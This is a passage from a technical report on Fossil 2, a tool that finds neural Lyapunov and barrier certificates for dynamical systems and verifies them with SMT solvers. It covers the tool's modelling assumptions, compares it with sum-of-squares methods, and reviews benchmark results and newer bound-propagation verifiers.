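They changed the other two terms as well. A penalty of the form max(0, z) has no effect once every sample is on the right side of 0, even if only barely. The resulting candidate is easy to refute at a state between two samples, so the loop needs many rounds. They replaced this penalty with a leaky ReLU, which equals z when z is positive and a small fraction of z when z is negative. The loss then keeps falling slightly as B moves further in the right direction. They capped this extra decrease so that training would not improve one condition at the expense of the others.

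### Z3, dReal and CVC5

The user chooses one of three solvers. Z3 handles only polynomials, which is enough for squaring neurons and equations like those of the spring. dReal, the solver used in the pendulum case study, also handles non-polynomial functions. According to Edwards and colleagues, CVC5, which is new in Fossil 2, also handles both. OXCAV, the Oxford research group behind the tool, recommends dReal on its project page, *FOSSIL*.

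The solver therefore limits which networks can be used. Neurons that square their input keep the certificate polynomial, but each additional squaring layer doubles its degree, and the formula soon becomes hard to check. Peruffo and colleagues alternated polynomial layers with linear ones, which add depth without raising the degree.

For polynomials there are algorithms that decide every formula exactly, though they can be extremely slow. Once the sine function is involved, no algorithm can decide every formula. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, got round this by asking for slightly less. They fix a small positive number δ and call a solver δ-complete if it always returns one of these two answers, correctly:

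- "unsatisfiable": no values satisfy the formula,
- "δ-satisfiable": some values satisfy the formula once we loosen every condition in it by δ.

Loosening x = 0 by δ gives |x| ≤ δ. Sometimes both answers are true, and the solver may then return either. Gao and colleagues proved that this weaker problem is solvable for formulas with sines and exponentials if every variable has a bounded range.

The answer "unsatisfiable" involves no tolerance. A solver of this type starts with a box that contains all the allowed values and computes guaranteed bounds on each expression over the whole box. It discards any part where the bounds rule out a solution. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the equation is x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, then y² is at least 4 and x − y² is at most −2, so the solver can discard that half of the box. It splits whatever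 it cannot discard and repeats the procedure on the pieces. If no piece is left, there is no solution. If the solver still cannot discard a piece once it is tiny, it stops and reports that piece, which may be a false alarm.

A poor choice of δ can therefore stop the loop from ever accepting a valid candidate, but it cannot make the loop accept an invalid one.

For example, the function (x² − 1)/1,000,000 proves the safety of x' = −x just as well as x² − 1 does. But if δ is 0.001, all its values and Lie derivatives between −3 and 3 are within δ of 0, so dReal may report a violation anywhere in that range. Multiplying the function by a million removes the false alarms. Similarly, a Lyapunov function and its Lie derivative are both 0 at the equilibrium, so a check with dReal has to leave out a tiny region around that point.

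Gao and colleagues argue that the false alarms have some value, because if a small perturbation would make a system unsafe, the system is hardly safe in practice. This argument is convincing when the formula describes the system's behaviour directly. When the formula describes a certificate, however, a false alarm may only mean that the function is too flat, and another function may prove the same system safe by a wide margin.

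The solver can also accept a false certificate if the formula it receives is wrong. In 2020, Peruffo and colleagues had the solver look for counterexamples with B = 0 and B' > 0. Consider the system x' = 1, which moves steadily right, with starting states from −2 to −1 and unsafe states from 1 to 2. The function B = x³ is negative on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. Its Lie derivative B' is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, the only point where B = 0. The 2020 query therefore has no solution and the candidate passes, even though every trajectory from the starting states enters the unsafe set. Fossil 2's query uses B' ≥ 0 instead, so x = 0 is a counterexample and the candidate fails.

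### Training a controller at the same time

If the system has an input, Fossil 2 trains a second network, the controller, to compute the input from the state. The loop stays the same. The dynamics f, and therefore the Lie derivative, now contain the controller's weights, so gradient descent on the same loss adjusts both networks.

Suppose the system is x' = x + u, which moves away from 0 when u = 0. The controller is u = −kx, with one weight k, and the candidate is V = x². The Lie derivative is 2x(x − kx) = 2(1 − k)x². It decreases as k grows at every sample except x = 0, so training raises k. Once k exceeds 1, V proves that the closed loop is stable.

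Control engineers often use a control Lyapunov function V, which has to satisfy a weaker condition: at every state other than the equilibrium, some input makes V decrease. For x' = x + u, the function x² qualifies because the input u = −2x makes it decrease whenever x ≠ 0. Such a function proves that the system can be stabilised, but it doesn't provide a controller. Engineers usually compute the input afterwards, for example by solving a small optimisation problem at the current state. Fossil 2 instead fixes the controller as an explicit function before the check, and its certificate is valid only for that controller.

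Edwards and colleagues chose this route because it gives the solver a simpler formula. To refute a control Lyapunov function, the solver must find a state where every possible input fails, so the formula contains a "for all" inside a "there is". *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended δ-complete solving to such formulas and applied it to control problems, but Edwards and colleagues expect this method to scale poorly. Fixing the controller removes the "for all", so the solver only has to search for a state.

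The disadvantage is that a good certificate can be rejected because the controller is poor. In the example above, k = ½ gives V' = x², so the solver rejects the pair even though V = x² would work with a larger k. Edwards and colleagues say neither approach is clearly better in general.

Joint training on the certificate loss alone turned out to be unreliable for properties where trajectories have to arrive somewhere. One plausible reason is that the Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of V by f, and both start out wrong. Chang and colleagues had a similar difficulty in 2019. Random starting weights seldom led to a good controller, so they started from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller designed for the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Edwards and colleagues added a term to the loss:

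L_u = (1/N) Σ ⟨d, f(d)⟩ / (‖d‖·‖f(d)‖).

Each summand is the cosine of the angle between the state d, seen as an arrow from the origin, and f(d), an arrow that gives the direction of motion. It is −1 if the system is moving straight towards the origin, 0 if it is moving sideways and +1 if it is moving straight away. The formula does not contain V, so in effect the term trains the controller against a ready-made certificate, the distance from the origin, while V is still unfinished. Using that distance makes sense only if the goal contains the origin.

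Some systems cannot satisfy this term at every state. If x is a position and y its velocity, then x' = 0 at the state (1, 0) whatever a motor does, so any motion there is perpendicular to the line to the origin. The spring scores 0 at this state even though it is stable. The term only guides training, so a system's failure to satisfy it cannot make a proof wrong, though it might slow the search.

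To test the term, Edwards and colleagues ran six control tasks ten times each with it and ten times each without it. Fossil 2 succeeded in 58 of 60 runs with the term (96.67%) and 48 of 60 without it (80%). Successful runs took 7.14 seconds on average with the term and 10.64 seconds without it. The improvement in reliability is substantial, but none of the six tasks has more than three state variables, and repeating a task ten times gives little evidence about other tasks.

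Users can add terms to the loss for other preferences, such as a penalty on large control inputs. The solver does not check these preferences, so a controller with a valid certificate may still require more torque than the motor can deliver.

### What the user has to supply

From the command line, Fossil 2 reads a short configuration file. For the run with the spring, it would contain the following:

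| Input | Choice for the spring |
|---|---|
| Number of state variables | 2 |
| Equations | x' = y, y' = −x − y |
| Type of time | continuous |
| Property | stability |
| Sets | the disc of radius 1 |
| Samples | 1000 |
| Certificate network | one layer of two squaring neurons |
| Controller network | none |
| Solver | Z3 |

The rows from the equations to the sets determine what a successful run proves. The sample size, the certificate network and the solver affect only whether Fossil 2 finds a proof and how long it takes. Choosing them well takes some experience. For example, if the certificate network had a single squaring neuron, V would be 0 along a line through the origin, and training could never produce a Lyapunov function.

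The command line accepts only a few shapes of set, such as balls and boxes. To use other shapes, the user has to run Fossil 2 from Python and write the dynamics twice. One version is for PyTorch, the library that trains the networks, and computes f for a whole batch of sample states at once. The other builds a formula for the solver. Edwards and colleagues explain that PyTorch and the solvers differ too much to share one definition. The two versions can look identical for polynomial equations, but a sine needs a different command in each. A custom set also needs both a formula for the solver and a procedure that draws samples.

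The two versions of the dynamics can disagree. If the training version is wrong, the learner produces candidates for the wrong system. The solver will probably reject them, and any candidate it accepts is still valid for the intended system. If the solver's version is wrong, Fossil 2 may return a correct proof about a system the user didn't mean to describe.

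## What does Fossil 2 assume about the environment, and which older assumptions does it drop?

Edwards and colleagues describe Fossil 2 as the only unified tool that finds neural certificates for problems with non-convex sets and non-polynomial dynamics. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ring is not convex, and neither is a pair of separate discs.) It is tempting to conclude that such a tool assumes little about the environment. But there are several kinds of assumption to consider. For a drone, they would be:

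- the form of the equations: whether they may contain sines and exponentials or only polynomials,
- knowledge of the equations: whether the user must know the drone's mass and drag exactly,
- disturbances: whether gusts may push the drone about,
- sensing: whether the controller must receive the whole state without error,
- the shape of the sets: whether obstacles may be curved, hollow or in several pieces,
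- the starting states: whether the proof covers every start or only those in a chosen region.

Fossil 2 assumes little about the form of the equations or the shape of the sets, but it makes strong assumptions about disturbances, sensing and how well we know the dynamics. Its proofs cover only initial states in a bounded region.

### Sums of squares

The main automated method before neural certificates was sum-of-squares programming. Most certificate conditions require that some function, such as V or −V', is never negative. This is hard to check for a general polynomial, but easy if the polynomial can be written as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it cannot be negative.

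Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, show how a computer finds the squares. Their example is

p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

Every term of p is a product of two of the expressions x², y² and xy. One can therefore write p as a quadratic expression in these three, with a symmetric matrix of coefficients Q whose rows are (2, t, 1), (t, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −1 − 2t). The number t is free because x²y² is both x² times y² and xy times xy. The polynomial is a sum of squares if some t makes Q positive semidefinite, which means that the quadratic expression is never negative, whatever three numbers replace x², y² and xy. With t = 1 this fails, since the numbers 0, 0 and 1 give −3. With t = −3 it works:

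p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

Every t from −3 to about −0.77 works. The solutions form an unbroken interval because any weighted average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The search is therefore a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Convex problems with this kind of matrix constraint are called semidefinite programs.

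To find a Lyapunov function, one also treats the coefficients of V as unknowns. Both V and −V' must be sums of squares, as *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) stresses. The problem is still convex because V' depends linearly on the coefficients of V. The user's guide *SOSTOOLS* (2013), by Papachristodoulou, Prajna and colleagues, describes a package that translates such problems into semidefinite programs and calls a solver.

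The method needs polynomial dynamics because it matches coefficients term by term. If the equations contain a sine, V' is usually not a polynomial, so there is no finite list of coefficients to match. Sometimes the equations can be made polynomial by adding variables. For the pendulum, sin x₁ and cos x₁ can replace x₁ as state variables, with the constraint that their squares add up to 1, which gives the system one extra variable.

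Some polynomials, such as 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y², are never negative but are not sums of squares. The method therefore misses some valid certificates, although Papachristodoulou and colleagues report that the restriction makes no difference in many practical cases.

### Nearly a proof

Semidefinite solvers calculate with rounded numbers and stop when the remaining mismatch is small, typically about 10⁻⁸ according to Martin-Dorel and Roux. The squares then add up to a polynomial very close to p, which doesn't yet prove anything about p.

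The result can also be badly wrong. In slides with the same title, Roux (2022) considers a program loop that starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5² and repeatedly sets x₁ to x₁x₂ and then x₂ to −x₁. An optimisation procedure returned, without any warning,

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

as a function that never becomes negative while the loop runs. But if the loop starts at (1.06, 1.06), p is about −2.4 after three rounds.

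One can often repair an approximate answer. Martin-Dorel and Roux measure the largest mismatch, multiply it by the number of rows of Q and subtract the result from each diagonal entry. If the matrix is still positive semidefinite, p is exactly a sum of squares. In their example, the amount to subtract is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With t = −2, Q would stay positive semidefinite even after subtracting 0.65, so the check succeeds easily. With t = −3, subtracting any positive amount stops Q from being positive semidefinite, so the check fails even though the exact decomposition above is correct. Such cases are common. Monniaux (2009) argues in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* that the translation into semidefinite programs generally produces degenerate problems, which numerical methods handle poorly.

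Another repair is to guess the exact numbers. For instance, *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) turns 0.41667 into 5/12, then uses Mathematica to verify the result. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) reviews more systematic versions, which round the entries of Q to fractions and then adjust them until every coefficient matches.

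Edwards and colleagues call the older methods "generally unsound". That is a fair description of the raw output of a semidefinite solver, but less so of sum-of-squares programming followed by an exact check. Fossil 2 also trains its networks with rounded numbers, and its proofs are sound only because an SMT solver checks the result. Fossil 2's advantage is that this check is part of the tool. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* (2026) recommends a similar approach, keeping the numerical solver and adding a certificate when someone has to trust the result.

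### What Fossil 2 drops

Fossil 2 does not require polynomial equations, since dReal can handle sines and exponentials. The pendulum's sine therefore goes into the configuration file as it is.

The certificate doesn't have to be a polynomial either. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses a system for which this matters:

x' = −x + xy,  y' = −y.

The function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. But x grows while y is above 1. From the state (1, 10), x climbs to about 810 before y falls to 1. V still falls from 100.7 to 14.4 over that time, because the logarithm grows slowly with x. For a start at (1, k), the peak of x grows exponentially with k. For large enough k, a polynomial that increases with x would be larger at the peak than at the start, so no polynomial can prove stability from every starting state.

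This example rules out a polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane, but on the disc of radius 1, x² + y² is a Lyapunov function for the same system. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites Peet's result that a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions if it converges exponentially fast near its equilibrium. Fossil 2 only works on bounded regions, so polynomial certificates exist for these systems too, though a neural template may make a certificate easier to find.

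Neural networks also sometimes fail where polynomials do. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) presents a stable system with two state variables and cubic equations that has no analytic Lyapunov function around its equilibrium. (A function is analytic if, near each point, it equals an infinite sum of powers.) Squaring, tanh, the sigmoid and softplus are all analytic, so any network built from them is too, and no such network can satisfy the full Lyapunov conditions for this system, however large it is.

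Fossil 2 accepts sets of any shape that the user can describe in code. Edwards and colleagues tested an initial set made up of separate pieces on a system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function valid everywhere.

Their comparison table gives Fossil 2 credit for non-convex problems and SOSTOOLS none, which is too harsh on the older method. Sum-of-squares programming needs sets described by polynomial inequalities, and these sets need not be convex or even connected. Take the barrier B = x² − 1 and the unsafe set 2 ≤ |x| ≤ 3, which consists of two intervals. This set contains exactly the states where (x² − 4)(9 − x²) ≥ 0, and

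x² − 1 = (1/13)(x² − 4)(9 − x²) + (1/13)(x⁴ + 23).

On the unsafe set the first term is at least 0 and the second is positive, so B is positive on both intervals.

Sum-of-squares methods need the search for coefficients to be convex, and barrier conditions can make it non-convex. Fossil 2's barrier condition applies only where B = 0. Expressing this with sums of squares requires adding a term λB, where λ is an unknown polynomial. If B is also unknown, the unknown coefficients multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. The same happens when searching for a controller and a Lyapunov function together. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) avoids the problem by having a language model propose B, so the sum-of-squares step only has to check a fixed function.

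Edwards and colleagues also mention methods based on linear programming, which impose other structural requirements. One such method requires the region to be convex with flat sides. Each side gives a linear expression that is never negative inside the region, so products of these expressions are never negative there either. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, 2 − x² = 1 + (1 − x)(1 + x), which proves that 2 − x² is positive. Finding the weights of such products is a linear program, which is a simpler problem than a semidefinite program.

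### What Fossil 2 keeps

The user must know the full equations, including every constant. In the pendulum case study, the configuration file contains 0.73575 and 0.0375, which are calculated from the exact mass, length and gravity. If the real mass is 0.16 instead of 0.15, the certificate applies to a different pendulum. It may still hold for the real one, but the solver has not checked that.

A partial remedy for safety is to treat the unknown constant as an extra state variable that never changes. For example, if x' = −px with p between 1 and 2, we add the equation p' = 0. The Lie derivative of B = x² − 1 is then −2p on the zero surface of B. This is at most −2, so one barrier covers every value of p. The remedy adds a dimension for each unknown constant. It doesn't work for stability, because p keeps its initial value instead of converging to a fixed equilibrium value.

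The equations must also be Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some fixed number L, the rates of change at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Any smooth formula meets this condition on a bounded region. It ensures that only one trajectory starts from each state. Without it, the equations may not determine the future. For example, under x' = √|x|, a system that starts at 0 can stay there or move along x = t²/4. The condition also excludes systems that switch abruptly, such as a ball that hits the floor or a heater with a thermostat.

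Fossil 2's system models have no term for disturbances or noise, so a certificate for a drone in still air does not cover the same drone in wind.

Sensing has to be complete and exact, because the controller computes its input from the true state. For example, the controller u = −2x brings the state of the system x' = x + u to 0. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the controller applies −2(x + 0.1), and the system settles at −0.2 instead. Many machines measure positions but not velocities, so software estimates the velocities. That software is part of the closed loop, but the proof covers it only if the user adds it to the equations.

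Fossil 2 requires a bounded domain, and its proof doesn't cover trajectories that start outside it. This is stricter than the older sum-of-squares method, which doesn't need a bounded domain because a sum of squares is non-negative on the whole space.

For stability claims, the user must also know where the equilibrium is. Edwards and colleagues place it at the origin, which usually means shifting the coordinates. But its position may depend on constants the user knows only roughly. For example, a weight on a spring hangs 10% further below the spring's natural length if it is 10% heavier. Even with perfect knowledge, the shift may be inexact. The system x' = cos x − x comes to rest at 0.739085..., a number with infinitely many decimals. If the user rounds it, the true equilibrium lies slightly off the origin. The Lie derivative is 0 at that point but must be negative there, so every candidate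 fails. The check can succeed only if it leaves out a small region around the origin, as it must with dReal anyway.

### White, grey and black boxes

Abate sorts models by how much we know about them. In a white-box model, we know every part and every parameter. In a grey-box model, we know some parameters only imprecisely, or cannot observe some of the state variables. For example, a pendulum model is a white box if we know the mass is exactly 0.15, and a grey box if we know only that it is between 0.14 and 0.16. We know a black-box component only through its inputs and outputs.

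Abate classes AI modules as black boxes, but whether a module is one depends on how much access the user has to its internals. The solver can analyze Fossil 2's own neural controllers because the formula contains all their weights, whereas a vision system that the user can only query is fully a black box.

Abate also distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no further observation removes. Weighing the pendulum again, for example, can reduce epistemic uncertainty about its mass. Aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from outside disturbances. Fossil 2 allows for neither kind. Methods that learn from data address epistemic uncertainty, and methods for disturbed or random systems address the aleatoric kind.

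In their latest paper, Edwards and colleagues write that Fossil is currently "limited to deterministic models". They plan to extend it to other kinds of model. The tool also requires more than determinism. For example, a pendulum of unknown mass in still air is deterministic, but Fossil 2 cannot prove that it is stable until someone supplies the mass.

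## How did Fossil 2 perform in tests?

In its makers' published tests, Fossil 2 found a certificate in almost every run. It failed much more often when other groups later tried it on larger collections of problems.

### The makers' own tests

For the tool paper, Edwards and colleagues ran Fossil 2 on 17 problems, 13 in continuous time and four in discrete time. They tested most properties on two problems, one with a controller to train and one without. Because training starts from random weights and random sample states, they ran each problem ten times with different random seeds. They counted a run as a failure if it reached its limit of 25 or 100 rounds without producing a certificate.

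Fossil 2 succeeded in 163 of the 170 runs. These seven problems show the range of results:

| Problem | State variables | Success | Mean time | Longest run | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable while avoid, with controller | 2 | 90% | 0.19 s | 0.58 s | 0.09 s |
| Safety in discrete time, with controller | 2 | 100% | 0.21 s | 0.28 s | 0.10 s |
| Stability, with controller | 2 | 100% | 0.25 s | 0.53 s | 0.02 s |
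| Reach-avoid-remain, with controller | 2 | 100% | 28 s | 106 s | 9.4 s |
| Reach and stay while avoid | 3 | 100% | 29 s | 87 s | 0.18 s |
| Region of attraction, with controller | 3 | 100% | 42 s | 312 s | 0.03 s |
| Safety | 8 | 70% | 124 s | 172 s | 32 s |

The solver took up nearly all the time not spent on training. In the region-of-attraction problem, runs took between 1.3 and 312 seconds, although the equations, sets and network shapes were the same each time. Training never took more than 0.04 seconds, so the variation came from the solver, which had to check a different function and controller in each run.

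The certificate network for the eight-state problem has ten linear neurons, so it computes only a weighted sum of the eight variables plus a constant. Even so, three of the ten runs failed, and the solver took about 93 of the 124 seconds in an average successful run.

The companion paper covers 26 continuous-time problems. For what appears to be the same eight-state problem, Edwards and colleagues report the same 70% success rate but a mean time of only 52 seconds. Training took 33 of those seconds, about as long as in the tool paper, so the solver must have needed only 19. Because the times differ so much between two papers on the same tool, they are only a rough guide to what a user would see.

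The lowest success rate in the companion paper is 50%, for the two-state system with an initial set in separate pieces and no polynomial Lyapunov function valid everywhere. The successful runs took 1.2 seconds on average and at most 2.6, so a user can try again with another seed. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of four attempts will succeed is 94%, and a certificate found on a later attempt is just as valid as one found on the first. However, the user also has to wait for the failed runs, which all the average times in both papers leave out.

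In the companion paper, Edwards and colleagues also test whether training the controller makes the task harder. In one version of a two-state reach-and-stay problem, the controller was a linear-quadratic regulator computed in advance. In the other, Fossil 2 trained the controller together with the certificate. All runs of both versions succeeded, taking 4.5 seconds on average with the regulator and 1.2 seconds with the trained controller. They call the results very similar and don't claim to outperform such regulators in general, since a regulator designed with other priorities might do better or worse.

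These success rates are encouraging, but the problems are small. In the tool paper, ten of the 17 systems have two state variables, six have three and one has eight. The largest certificate network has two layers of ten neurons, or about 150 adjustable numbers. Ten runs per problem also leave a lot of uncertainty. A tool with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in nine.

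Edwards and colleagues also chose the test problems. They took those in the companion paper from earlier work on certificates and made some harder, for instance by using disconnected sets. More important, they used networks with different sizes and activation functions for different problems. The success rates therefore show how Fossil 2 performs with a network that suits the problem, which a new user first has to find. The tool paper lists automatic selection of activation functions as future work.

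### Improvement over the first release

Edwards and colleagues also compared the two releases on four problems from the first release's test suite, using the same networks for both. Both releases solved one of the two stability problems in every run, taking about 0.2 seconds, and the other in 90% of runs. On the latter, Fossil 2 cut the mean time from 11.7 to 5.6 seconds.

The gains were much larger for barrier certificates. On a problem called Barr1, the success rate rose from 10% to 100%, and on Barr3 it rose from 50% to 100%. The mean time for Barr3 fell from 102 to 29 seconds. For Barr1 it fell from 100 to 7 seconds, but the 100-second figure comes from the only run that succeeded. Edwards and colleagues credit a better loss function, better communication between the learner and the verifier, and leaner code.

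The choice of network can affect the results as much as the choice of release. The tool paper used five sigmoid neurons for Barr1, while the companion paper used ten linear ones. With the linear network, the first release's success rate rose from 10% to 40%, and its successful runs took 1 second instead of 100. Fossil 2 succeeded in every run with both networks, and its mean time fell from 7 seconds to 0.27 with the linear one.

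The stability problems in the original suite may be fairly easy. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that can only sample the dynamics, without access to the equations. The method found Lyapunov functions for seven of eight polynomial systems from that suite.

### Comparison with sum-of-squares tools

Edwards and colleagues did not test Fossil 2 directly against sum-of-squares programming. They rely instead on the first release's results against SOSTOOLS and other tools. In the tool paper, they report that the first release was faster and more robust. They repeat this in the introduction to their latest paper, but later in the same paper they call the results "comparable".

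Independent tests give a less favourable picture for stability. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, gave several tools 300 seconds per system on the same machine to find a Lyapunov function. They used 109 systems from the control literature and 600 generated ones. ANLC and LyZNet are two other neural tools. SLyM is their own method, in which a language model proposes the terms of a function and a convex program computes the coefficients. The table shows how many systems each tool solved:

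| Systems | Fossil 2 | ANLC | LyZNet | SOSTOOLS | SLyM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 from the literature | 50 | 63 | 44 | 68 | 92 |
| 400 generated, polynomial | 23 | 43 | 9 | 174 | 218 |
| 200 generated, non-polynomial | 49 | 34 | 19 | not applicable | 108 |

SOSTOOLS solved more than seven times as many of the generated polynomial systems as Fossil 2 did. Fossil 2 was the best of the three neural tools on the non-polynomial systems, which SOSTOOLS cannot handle.

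Two features of the test probably put Fossil 2 at a disadvantage. First, Fu and colleagues accept a function that never increases along trajectories, whereas Fossil 2 looks for one that strictly decreases. In the system x' = y, y' = −x, for example, trajectories are circles around the origin. The function x² + y² is constant along each circle, which proves that trajectories stay near the origin. But no function can strictly decrease all the way round a circle, because it must return to its starting value, so Fossil 2 is bound to fail on this system. The method for generating systems guarantees only that some function never increases, so the collection may contain systems of this kind. Second, the counts include functions that passed numerical checks without a formal proof, whereas Fossil 2 returns only functions that its solver has accepted. These differences may account for part of the gap,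 but the test doesn't show how much.

The results for barrier certificates are more even. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, ran Fossil on 13 safety problems with ten seeds each. Fossil solved every problem in at least some runs, including five with non-polynomial equations. They also tested PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool, which solved six of the problems in every run but couldn't handle the other seven. On the six that PRoTECT solved, each tool was faster on average three times. Fossil took 0.5 seconds on a three-state polynomial system, where PRoTECT took 17, but 10 seconds on a four-state linear system, where PRoTECT took 0.8.

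Sum-of-squares programming may have an advantage over Fossil in discrete time. *Controlled Reach-avoid Set Computation for Discrete-time Polynomial Systems via Convex Optimization* (2025) adapts such a method to safety problems and reports that the method was more efficient than existing tools, including Fossil. In the discrete-time tests by Fossil 2's makers, every run succeeded, but all the systems had only two state variables.

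### Systems with more state variables

Fossil succeeded in 124 of its 130 runs in the tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues. It succeeded in 70% of runs on a six-state linear system and 80% on an eight-state linear system, and the eight-state system took 48 seconds on average. Yet it solved a nine-state system with sine terms in every run, after one round of training and in 1.6 seconds on average.

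That result is less surprising once one looks at the equations. In the region under study, all nine variables are between −0.3 and 0.3. The first variable grows at a rate of at least 0.976, and the second changes at a rate equal to the third. The starting states have x₁ between −0.3 and 0 and the other variables between −0.2 and 0.3. In the unsafe states, x₁ is between −0.2 and −0.15 and the others are between −0.3 and −0.25. A barrier certificate for this problem is

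B = −0.32x₁ − x₂ − 0.297.

The certificate is at most −0.001 on the starting states and at least 0.001 on the unsafe ones, and its Lie derivative is below −0.012 throughout the region. It depends on only two of the nine variables, and the calculation doesn't involve the sines.

The eight-state linear system also has a simple solution. All its variables start between 0.9 and 1.1, and all are between −2.2 and −1.8 in the unsafe states. Standard linear algebra gives a weighted sum s of the eight variables, with positive weights, that obeys s' = −s. The sum starts positive and stays positive as it decays towards 0, but it is negative at every unsafe state. So B = −s − c is a barrier certificate for any small enough positive c. Fossil needed 17 rounds on average to find a certificate for this system, and found none in two of the ten runs. The number of state variables is therefore a poor measure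 of a problem's difficulty, and a few successes on large systems are weak evidence of how well the tool scales.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared Fossil with their own method on 13 problems. Their method solved every problem in every run, but Fossil had the shorter mean time on four of them, so the results don't support their description of Fossil as "consistently slower". On one of the four, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and their method took 19. Fossil ran on a more powerful laptop than their method did.

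*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* reports a larger test of scaling on 1,000 generated polynomial systems with two to five state variables. The generator starts from a random polynomial B and builds a system for which B is a certificate. For example, B = x² + 2y² − 1 has the gradient (2x, 4y), so motion against the gradient gives x' = −2x and y' = −4y. Adding 4y to the first equation and −2x to the second makes the trajectories turn but doesn't change the Lie derivative, which stays at −4x² − 16y². The generator then places the starting states where B is low and the unsafe states where it is high.

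Since these systems are safe by construction, each failure means the tool missed a certificate. Fossil 2 had ten attempts per system, each with different settings, and a system counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table also includes PENBMI, a numerical solver for the non-convex form of the sum-of-squares search, and the paper's own small language model, which proposes barrier certificates.

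| State variables | Fossil 2 | Fossil 2, mean time | PENBMI | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 1.3 s | 54.8% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 4.1 s | 38.8% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 16.8 s | 24.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 24.3% | 35.0 s | 27.2% | 50.0% |

Fossil 2 was the best of the three on systems with two or three state variables, but its success rate fell by about half from three to four variables and kept falling. The language model had an advantage because it was trained on 100,000 systems from the same generator, whereas Fossil 2 starts from scratch on each problem. That makes the comparison hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain Fossil 2's decline. Edwards and colleagues expect such a decline in their companion paper, because training scales well with the number of state variables but SMT solving generally doesn't.

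## How do newer methods verify larger systems?

Newer methods keep the certificates but change the SMT check, the step that slows Fossil 2 down. Most of them bound the formula with linear functions or break the problem into pieces that are easy to check one by one, rather than reasoning exactly about the whole formula.

### Why the SMT check gets slow

dReal works on boxes of states, and cuts a box into smaller ones when it can't discard it. Halving every side gives 4 boxes for a pendulum and 256 for a system with eight state variables. Cutting every side into 100 would bring back the 10¹⁶ cells that make formal abstraction impractical, so dReal depends on discarding large boxes early.

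Extra neurons make that harder. The simplest way to bound a formula over a box treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. For x between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. A network's Lie derivative repeats the state variables thousands of times. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, each partial derivative of the network is a sum of 64 × 64 = 4,096 products, and each product contains the slope of a second-layer neuron, which depends on all 64 neurons of the first layer. This repetition can loosen the bounds, and with looser bounds the solver needs smaller boxes before it can discard them.

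For polynomial formulas, Z3 can use cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an exact algebraic method that avoids loose bounds. But its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that SMT solvers also make little use of graphics processors, which do the same simple calculation on thousands of inputs at once. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, can use these processors to bound a formula on tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously.

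### Straight-line bounds

α,β-CROWN relies on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, layer by layer. Take a network with two ReLU neurons. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The true values of N lie between 0 and 1. If we track only each neuron's range, the first neuron is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so we can conclude only that N is between −1 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove that N is never negative.

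Now bound each neuron by straight lines in x. On this interval the first neuron equals x + 1 exactly. The second lies above the line x and below the line ½(x + 1), which joins its two end points. Therefore

N ≥ (x + 1) − ½(x + 1) = ½(x + 1) ≥ 0,  N ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1.

These bounds are exact because the terms in x partly cancel. Ranges would miss this cancellation because they don't show how each value depends on x. In a larger network, α,β-CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each layer with such lines until only the inputs are left. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as one gradient.

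Verifying a barrier condition takes more than bounds on the network, because the Lie derivative multiplies the network's gradient by the dynamics. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound the network, its gradient and the dynamics. They bound the slope of each activation function above and below with lines, then use the chain rule to combine these into bounds on the gradient. They approximate the dynamics by a tangent plane with a guaranteed bound on the error. For example, x approximates sin x with an error below 0.0005 when |x| ≤ 0.1.

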